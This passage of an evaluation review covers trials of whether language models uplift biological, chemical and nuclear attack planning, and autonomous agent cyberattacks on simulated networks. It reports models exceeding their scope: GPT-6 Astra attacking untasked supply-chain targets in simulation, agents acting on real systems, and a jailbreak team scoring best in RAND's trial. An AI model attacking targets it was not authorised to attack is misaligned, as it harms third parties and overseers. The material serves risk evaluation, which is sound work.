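The internet-only group also bears on the question of borrowed knowledge, because both groups can reach much the same papers, manuals and videos. A difference between their results therefore mostly reflects what the model does with human knowledge, such as picking out the relevant part, explaining it or correcting a user's mistake. If there is no difference, the model may still know a great deal, but using it hasn't made people any better at the task than searching the internet would.

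Keeping models away from the internet-only group has become harder now that search engines show answers written by models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had these participants use a search tab without AI answers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked models on the computers and the network, but 4 of 76 people still reported occasional AI use. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Participants also know which group they are in, which may affect their confidence and effort.

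### Small trials of attack planning

RAND, a US research organisation, ran the best-known early trial. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) describes teams of experts who played malicious groups planning a hypothetical biological attack. The twelve main teams had three members each, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models.

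Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, reported the final results. Judges scored each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than teams with only the internet, and teams with the other model scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack.

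A difference counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Across both models, the average difference was a loss of 0.22 points, and chance alone would produce one at least that large 64% of the time. But a trial can easily miss a real effect. Its statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, is low when there are few participants or when their scores vary a lot for other reasons. RAND had a dozen teams, and its researchers acknowledged that the results were sensitive to who was in each one. Working backwards from the 64% suggests that the true difference could have been anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8.

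RAND's trial is decent evidence that models from 2023 didn't transform what experts could plan, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Walsh (2024) similarly argued soon afterwards that neither RAND's trial nor another recent experiment was conclusive. The highest score in RAND's trial went to a separate team that specialised in jailbreaks. One team's plan is only an anecdote, but it suggests that skill with models matters.

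OpenAI ran a larger trial in 2024 with 50 experts and 50 students, some of whom had GPT-4 as well as the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as mild uplift at most, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Anthropic's 2025 trial of plan-writing gave a very different result. Gupta and colleagues list an uplift of 2.53 times for participants with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for those with Claude Sonnet 4. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The uplift figures are ratios, so they don't show how good the plans were. With only eight to ten people in each group, one unusually good plan can change the average a lot.

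### A trial without an internet group

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial of the open model Beam. Reflection, the company that makes Beam, wanted to know whether releasing it would add to the danger from open models that were already available. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus from a past pandemic. Ten could use only Beam, and ten could use only Kimi K3, a competing open model. An expert then graded each protocol against 14 requirements.

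Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant and concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no internet-only group. Nearly everyone scored zero, so the task was probably too hard for these participants in five hours. On such a task, a moderately helpful model and a useless one would produce almost the same scores.

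Refusals may also have affected the comparison. In a separate test of dangerous biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If this difference held during the trial, it explains some of the gap between the two models' results.

### Writing a plan and revising one

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial of planning, published in July 2026. They work at Amazon and at Nemesys Insights, a firm that studies security threats, and tested an Amazon model before its release. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper reports 527 "red teams", which seem to have been individual participants. (The groups it lists add up to 531.) For three of the four fields, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject. The nuclear field had no minimum.

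Each participant received a scenario with a fictional attacker, a goal, a target and a budget, and planned the remaining stages, such as acquiring materials and avoiding detection. So the trial doesn't show whether the model would have helped them choose a goal or a target.

The researchers divided participants into three groups:

| Group | Day 1 (six hours) | Day 2 (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Write a plan with the internet | Revise it with the model |
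| Control only | Write a plan with the internet | Not present |
| Treatment only | Write a plan with the model | Not present |

This design separates two types of uplift. Generative uplift is the improvement when people use a model to write a plan from scratch. The researchers measured it by comparing the treatment-only plans with all the day-one plans written without the model. Revisionist uplift is the improvement when people use a model to revise a plan they already have. The researchers measured it by comparing each crossover participant's two versions.

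The distinction is useful because a real user might come to a model with a draft or with nothing. A draft already has a structure, so the model may only fill gaps or fix errors. A user without one may get a better structure from the model, or may accept a bad one because they have no ideas of their own to compare it with. In at least one of the four fields, the two measures moved significantly in opposite directions.

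The revisionist measure lacks a control, because nobody revised a plan on day two without the model. Crossover participants had four more hours and a fresh look at their work, which would probably have improved many plans even without the model. A fourth group that revised its plans with only the internet would have shown how much of the improvement came from the model.

Experts scored each plan without knowing which group it came from, and facilitators removed phrases that revealed the use of a model. To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appear in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. Only the improvement in the radiological plans met these criteria.

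| Field | Material uplift? | Expert-level instruction from the model | Chance of success, technical experts | Chance of success, operational experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 23% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 25% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 25% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 14% |

The third column gives the share of cases in which experts rated the model's teaching equal to that of an experienced instructor with a PhD. The last two columns give the experts' average estimate of the chance that a plan made with the model would get as far as delivering the weapon or, in the nuclear scenario, the stolen material.

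A model can apparently teach at an expert level without helping people write better plans than they would with the internet. In the chemical field, experts rated most of the model's instruction highly, but the plans showed no technical improvement. Perhaps participants couldn't turn good explanations into a good plan within a day, or the internet already had good enough explanations.

A model could also have helped people and still been found to give "no material uplift", because an improvement had to reach 10 percentage points to count. Doubling the estimated chance of success from 3.5% to 7% would have fallen far short. The rule also excludes a model that helps people write plans but not revise them. However, the missing fourth group makes revisionist uplift look larger than it was, which somewhat strengthens the negative results.

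The two panels of experts gave quite different estimates. For biological plans, technical experts put the chance of success at 7%, while operational experts, who study terrorism or have worked in security, put it at 25%. Nobody can check which panel was closer, because that would require carrying out the plans. The comparison between the groups that wrote the plans is more reliable than either estimate, because the same kinds of experts scored every group's plans.

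### Novices, experts and models on the same questions

Questions with known answers avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology tasks to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The participants could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, or only the internet.

Novices with models were roughly three and a half times as accurate as those without, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. The paper says they were 4.16 times more accurate, and other researchers have repeated this claim, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong, and these were about 0.21 with models and 0.05 without.

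That is still a large improvement, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1. But even with models, novices got more than four in five of these questions wrong. The results for six of the eight sets also depend on just ten people, who each answered many questions and alternated between having models and only the internet. The other 47 participants, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each.

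In one of the long tasks, participants with models did no better than those with only the internet, scoring 53.4% compared with 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone the paper that described the method. They suspect that this left less for a model to add, because participants had to read the right source but not search for it. This explanation fits the result well, since people who already have the right document should gain little if a model mainly helps by finding it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so its scores are less reliable than the rest.

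Novices with models beat experts without models on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. However, the novices had more time, up to 90 minutes per question compared with 15 to 30 for the experts.

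Models alone often scored higher than novices using models. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. On another set of practical biology questions, a model alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. Most novices could have improved their results by pasting the question into the model and copying its answer.

Participants' efforts to check the models may partly explain the gap between their scores and the best model's. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models. Checking a model is sensible, but a novice may not know enough to do it well and may reject a correct answer. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Another reason for the gap is that researchers can identify the best model after marking the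 answers, while participants had to choose without knowing which was best.

There were exceptions. On questions about working with human pathogens, assisted novices scored 41.3% and models alone averaged 41.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers take this as a sign that people and models can work well together on open-ended problems. But a few participants found some of these questions posted online, which may have raised the novices' score.

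The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows a similar gap between a model's knowledge and what people do with it. Beam correctly answered 52% of the text-only questions in a newer version of the virology test, compared with 21.1% for experts, yet nine of the ten novices who used it scored zero for their protocols. This comparison is loose because answering multiple-choice questions and writing a complete protocol are very different tasks, but it does show that a model's high score on questions poorly predicts what a novice will achieve with it.

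These findings bear on planning without a person's direction. If the person in an uplift trial makes the answers worse, the trial underestimates how much the model could help someone who interfered less. But the evidence so far concerns answers to set questions. A model that answers better alone may still need someone to direct a long project.

Having a model also made people more confident, but it did not make them wrong more often at a given level of confidence. When participants said they were 100% sure, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%. A novice who relied on these judgements in a real project would carry on with many wrong answers, which might waste weeks of laboratory work rather than just lose marks on a test.

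### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested practical work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks together resembled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using materials chosen for a safe trial. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and training only in safety and the use of language models. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

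The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, molecular cloning and producing a virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. Under the researchers' statistical test, about 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to finish for the difference from 5 of 76 to be significant. If models doubled a novice's chance of success, we would expect about ten finishers with models and five without, and a rough calculation suggests that a trial of this size would miss that effect about seven times in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success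 rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. In the cell-growing task, 53 of 77 people with models succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without, and this difference was significant. People with models also finished the task about six days sooner.

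Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. More people in the model group than in the internet group completed each step, except the last step of molecular cloning. They also pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Still, both results favored the model group, so models probably gave a modest benefit that the main measure was too coarse to show.

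Models helped less with molecular cloning, where participants had to choose particular pieces of DNA and reagents, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they weren't more likely to request the right ones. The mistakes were mostly in information that the model could have given correctly in text, rather than in the participants' lab technique.

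Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Why the results differ

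*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates directly, because the studies range from written questions to laboratory work. The differences between the trials still help explain their results.

| Trial | Models | Participants | Task | Comparison with the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | From 2023 | 12 main teams of experts | Attack plans | No significant difference |
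| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 experts and 50 students | Biological threat tasks | Mild uplift at most |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 4 models | 8 to 10 per group | Plan-writing | 2.53 and 1.70 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | From 2025 | 57 novices | Biology tasks on a computer | About 5% to 17% correct |
| Hong and colleagues | From mid-2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% against 6.6% finished |
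| Gupta and colleagues | One unreleased model | 527 people, mostly with some training | Attack plans in four fields | Material uplift in one field |

Better models are an obvious explanation for the change between 2024 and 2025, but they can't explain the gap between the computer tasks and the laboratory, because both of those trials used leading models from the same three companies at about the same time.

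The kind of work explains more of that gap. Participants answering questions on a computer only needed the right answer, while those in the laboratory also had to carry out the procedure, notice what had gone wrong and try again, often over several days. This partly fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about practical skill. Most people in both groups failed, as she would expect. But models helped most with growing cells, which requires careful technique, and did badly at choosing DNA, which mainly requires information.

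Participants' skills may account for some of the differences too. On a computer task that involved designing DNA fragments, participants with models scored 77.8% and those without scored 16.7%. In the laboratory, models often gave people wrong sequences for a task that seems related. Participants in the computer task could program, so they could have a model write code and then run it. The laboratory participants had a wider range of backgrounds. The tasks weren't identical, so this is only a plausible explanation.

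Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts may gain mainly speed and breadth. The trials offer limited support for this. In the cell-growing task, Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much a model helped, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Beam's participants had no scientific education and nearly all scored zero, but the trial had no internet-only group to show how much the model helped them.

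The difficulty of the task also limits what a trial can show. If almost nobody succeeds, a trial needs hundreds of people to detect even a doubling of the success rate. If almost everyone succeeds with the internet alone, a model can add little. Partial scores help, as scoring the 22 laboratory steps did, but someone who completes more steps may still never finish the task.

A person directed the work in all of these trials. That is hard to avoid in laboratory tasks, because somebody has to handle the equipment unless a robot can. For written plans, Gupta and colleagues could also have had the model write plans alone from the same scenarios, with the same experts scoring them blind. If those plans had scored higher than the ones people wrote with the model, the novices would have been weaker planners than the model.

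## Simulated attacks carried out by agents alone

The uplift trials don't show what a model could do on its own. Cyberattacks are a good way to test this because an agent can do all the practical work on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds imitation company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets agents attack them without a human operator.

### What a simulated network tests

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. Each challenge tests a specific skill. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025.

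A range tests whether an agent can combine such skills into a whole attack. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. The agent has to discover many of the facts that a formal planning puzzle would give it at the start, and it may have to change its plan because of what it finds halfway through.

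The testers still set the goal, tell the agent to attack, provide its tools and budget, and give it access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. They also build the network with weaknesses, so there is always a way through. In a later range test that OpenAI describes, the prompt listed which networks the agent could attack and which were off limits.

The Last Ones has no active defenders and lacks security software that real companies often have. The agent also isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

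An agent that completes the range has planned its steps without human direction, but a person gave it the goal. It may also have used methods that people have described many times.

### Results on the 32-step range

Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

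AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before. The earlier version had got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure showed little about how well it could attack industrial systems.

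Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and two equally good versions would quite often differ by three successes. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Today had reported 2 of 10 from AISI's first test of the model in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who see GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of cyber tests as a reason to be less alarmed about Mythos Preview. The comparison suggests that Mythos Preview isn't unique, but this is little reassurance, because it is also evidence that the ability to carry out long simulated attacks doesn't depend on one company's training methods.

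More recent tests have used harder targets. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave agents a goal and current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted weakness or prepared route. The success rate on the easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on the medium ones from 15% to 30%. Astra also did better than Sol on a separate set of multi-stage attacks that tests planning, adapting and recovering from failures. The tests without planted weaknesses are better evidence that an agent can find its own way in, because nobody could guarantee beforehand that a way existed.

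### The arithmetic of long plans

Sinha and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that an agent is equally reliable at every step and never repairs a mistake. Under that assumption, an agent that gets 90% of steps right has about a 3% chance (0.9³²) of completing 32 steps. At 98% per step, the chance is about 52%.

The calculation can also be reversed to estimate reliability per step from the completion rate. Finishing 3 times in 10 corresponds to about 96.3%, and finishing 6 times in 10 corresponds to about 98.4%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview really differ this much, the newer one fails less than half as often per step.

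But the assumption doesn't fit the range results very well. If a run ended at its first mistake, an agent averaging 16 steps would need about 95.3% reliability per step and should finish about one run in five. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs. That could be bad luck, since such an agent would have about a 9% chance of finishing none, but the steps probably differ in difficulty. An agent that gets through the easy steps but always stops at the same hard one will never finish, even if its average reliability is high.

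### Noticing and repairing mistakes

An agent can also repair some of its mistakes. The table shows what happens if the agent gets one more try, with the same chance of success, whenever it notices that a step has failed.

| Chance of getting a step right | Finishes 32 steps with no repairs | Finishes if it notices half its mistakes | Finishes if it notices 80% of its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
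| 90% | 3% | 16% | 40% |
| 95% | 19% | 43% | 68% |
| 98% | 52% | 72% | 87% |

An agent that gets 90% of steps right and notices most of its mistakes is almost as likely to finish as one that gets 95% right and notices half. A short test that gives the agent one attempt at each question wouldn't measure how well it notices mistakes. But an agent that doesn't notice a mistake may build the rest of its plan on a false result, which is worse than assumed in the table.

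An agent's ability to repair its mistakes also depends on failed attempts having few consequences. Without defenders, a hypothetical agent that gets 90% of steps right, notices every mistake and can retry without limit will always finish. If each failed try has a one-in-five chance of alerting a defender who shuts the agent out, its chance of finishing 32 steps falls to about half. These numbers are invented, but they show why a score from an undefended range can't simply be carried over to a defended one. AISI says it is adding active defences to its ranges.

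### Larger token budgets

Exploring, checking and retrying all use tokens, so an agent's token budget limits how much it can do. AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges. The agents kept making progress as the budget grew, and AISI expects Mythos Preview would have gone further with more tokens.

On its shorter cyber tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens, which it calls a relatively low limit. It uses this limit partly to compare models over time and partly because recent models solve nearly everything without it. GPT-5.5, for example, always solved five of the six longest tasks within the limit, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Recent models benefit most from a larger token budget.

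A low score with a small budget is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't plan the attack. AISI also used a simple harness, and says that better software, such as specialised attack toolkits, would raise the scores. But tokens cost money, so an attack that is possible with a huge budget may not be worth paying for.

### Time horizons

Testing on one range doesn't measure how performance changes with the length of a task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this with hundreds of software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure, called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person takes.

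METR first estimates how long people need for each task, usually by timing them. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In a common form of such a curve, the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵝ).

*H* is the 50% horizon, the task length *t* at which the chance of success is 50%. *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%.

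A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a human expert, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Digital Today mentions a cyber task that GPT-5.5 solved in under 11 minutes and that might take an expert about 12 hours.

The two horizons can differ greatly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80% for Claude Opus 4.6. If an agent made mistakes at a constant rate and couldn't repair them, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% one, or nearly four hours. The actual gap is much larger, which suggests that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty.

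METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, support this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running 500 copies helps a lot with tasks an agent sometimes solves, but probably very little with tasks it always fails.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliable performance. That's right for someone who needs one particular plan to work, but an attacker who can try many poorly defended targets with little to lose may not need an 80% success rate. Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon is more useful depends on how much a failed attempt would set the attacker back.

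### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent completes and some that it fails. The best agents now complete some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR has little evidence about where their success starts to fall. For example, its best estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

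In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a reported horizon of 30 hours might have a true horizon of 15 or 60. The Last Ones, at an estimated 20 hours, would also be beyond the reliable part of METR's scale, but a single range is not enough to measure horizons that long reliably.

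Choices in the analysis also matter more in this region. METR (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the evidence that horizons are growing quickly is stronger than the evidence for any particular model's horizon.

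Equal growth on the scale may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

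AISI's own time horizons for cyber tasks have the same problem. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted, but AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them. AISI can't tell whether progress has sped up or these models are exceptions.

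### Newer measurements and messier work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

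Agents also show limits in OpenAI's own research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 they succeeded on 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates varied widely by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to run models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He estimates that projections from METR's scale are 33 and 41 times too long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR's testers come to a task with little background, while a company's own researchers already know the project and may do the same work much faster. Real tasks are also messier, and their success is harder to judge.

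This applies to some parts of an attack more than others. Breaking into a particular machine is easy to check, like many benchmark tasks, so agents may do it about as well as the benchmarks suggest. Choosing a target, deciding whether stolen information is worth anything, and guessing what a defender will do require more judgement, and the range leaves out most of these tasks.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists further ways in which METR's original tasks are easier than real work. Very few punish mistakes, few require careful use of limited resources, and none involves competing with another agent. An attack on a well-defended company could involve all three. A time horizon measured on those tasks therefore probably overestimates the length of the plans an agent can carry out against someone trying to stop it.

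### Attacks that nobody requested

In the range tests, people told the agents to attack, but in September 2026 AISI reported simulated attacks that nobody had asked for. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, turned off. Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

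These were supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers that it relies on. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, likewise reports that independent tests found Astra going beyond its permitted scope. The AISI test was a full simulation, so no real system was at risk. (In a separate exercise with live internet access, AISI found that agents had also acted on real systems.)

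Each rate depends on both how often a model attempts an attack and how often its attempts succeed. Sol's 6.3% could mean it rarely tried, or that it tried in half the runs and usually failed. Astra's higher rate therefore doesn't prove that Astra is more inclined to exceed its instructions.

OpenAI claims the opposite, that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results could be right. Ordinary coding work may offer few reasons to attack anyone, whereas a cyber test gives the agent attack tools and a target it may struggle to reach. A more capable model could also attempt fewer unrequested attacks but complete more of them. Reporting attempts separately from completed attacks would help to show whether this explains the difference.

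At least in simulation, then, a model can form and carry out a harmful subplan without a person directing it to. The subplan probably still depended on human knowledge, since people have written extensively about supply-chain attacks. A person also gave the agent its overall task. The result isn't evidence that Astra had a harmful goal of its own, because an agent may attack an outside target simply to finish its assignment.

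Tayyar Madabushi and his colleagues at Bath considered models predictable and controllable because people have to give them instructions. In these simulations, people did give the agent instructions, but in more than a quarter of runs it still attacked something they hadn't told it to attack.

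## Comparisons with and without tools, memory and search

Agents' scores on AISI's simulated company network depended on their token budget as well as on the model. Any such score measures a model together with its harness, budget and elicitation. A model that fails with one combination of these might still succeed with another.

One can write a model's ability as

ability(*m*) = max *S*(*m*, *h*, *b*, *e*),

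where *S* is the score of model *m* with harness *h*, budget *b* and elicitation *e*, and the maximum runs over every choice of the last three. A test measures *S* for one choice, so it gives only a lower bound on ability. OpenAI describes its own safety tests in these terms, because more prompting, further training, longer runs or a different harness might bring out more than its testers saw.

A larger computing budget can matter even when the model stays the same. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that does more computing in parallel. OpenAI usually applies GPT-5.5's safety results to both, but it tests Pro separately where the setting could change the risk. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a related model, does better than GPT-5.5 on most of OpenAI's biology tests, but OpenAI expects Pro to beat it in some areas because Pro runs with roughly ten times the computing budget.

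Taken literally, though, the maximum overstates what the model itself can do. A harness that contained a finished attack would let almost any model succeed, but the success would be due to whoever wrote the harness. The result therefore has to include both the size of the gain and what knowledge the addition supplied.

### A toolkit for simulated attacks

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested an addition that gives models a lot of help. They first had models attack simulated networks without it, by typing commands. The models often pursued irrelevant tasks or got the commands wrong, and on ten of the networks they completed only 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks.

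The researchers then built Incalmo, a toolkit that translates the model's choices into commands. The model chooses among five kinds of task, such as scanning the network or moving to another machine, and ordinary programs carry out the task. The toolkit also records what the attack has found so far.

The main test used 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted each network five times with and without the toolkit, for up to 75 minutes per attempt. Without the toolkit, the model had a prompt that the researchers wrote with an expert from a leading AI company.

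| Result for Claude Sonnet 4 | With the toolkit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at least one target in at least one attempt | 37 of 40 networks | 3 of 40 |
| Reached at least one target in all five attempts | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Reached every target over the five attempts | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The figure of 37 comes from the most generous measure, which suits an attacker who would accept any one of several databases but not one who needs a particular database on the first try. The difference is still far too large to be due to chance. The most expensive run cost about $15.

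The networks had no defenders, and all their flaws were already known. Anthropic, summarising an earlier version of the study that used ten networks, adds that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. An attacker would need new tools to threaten real networks.

### Whose expertise was it?

The toolkit contains expertise borrowed from people. It includes a library of known flaws with ready-made ways to exploit them, and its five tasks reflect how experienced professionals divide up an attack.

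To find out which parts of the toolkit mattered, Singer and colleagues replaced its five broad tasks on ten of the networks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, much like the ones the toolkit uses. None of ten models succeeded on any network. So having the right actions available wasn't enough without knowing how to combine them into a useful task, and the toolkit's programmers had already done that part of the planning when they built the broad tasks.

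The researchers also kept the five tasks but had a language model carry them out. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the planning and all the execution, the attack failed on all three networks they tried. When the model took over just one kind of task, the attack could succeed on all three, depending on the task. However, they limited the model to ten interactions per task to save money, and it might have done better with a higher limit.

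Caldera, an attack simulator with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, also largely failed on these networks. This suggests that a stock of expert actions isn't enough on its own. But Caldera didn't have Incalmo's five tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution. A better control would keep the toolkit and replace the model with a simple rule, such as trying every available task in turn.

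Some evidence suggests that such a rule might do fairly well. With the toolkit, the choice of model mattered little. Each of ten models succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks, and small models with the toolkit did better than large ones without it. The models' planning was also far from perfect. They sometimes stopped after reaching one target, although they could have used the toolkit to find routes to others.

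OpenAI reports a similar comparison in the system card, or safety report, for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that can browse the web and operate a computer. Testers gave models two simulated networks to attack under three conditions: with only the goal, with a rough plan, or with part of the code for a solution. No model solved either network with only the goal or with the plan, even with 12 attempts. With the partial code, three models solved both with high accuracy, scored on single attempts.

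A person who supplied only the plan would not have helped these models enough. They lacked knowledge of how to carry out its steps. (The code also reveals something about the plan, so the test doesn't separate the two completely.)

These results date from 2025, so the toolkit's 3 of 40 is not a current estimate of what models can do unaided. Models have since completed AISI's 32-step range with a simple harness. The ranges are different, but newer models can probably supply much of what earlier ones needed from a toolkit.

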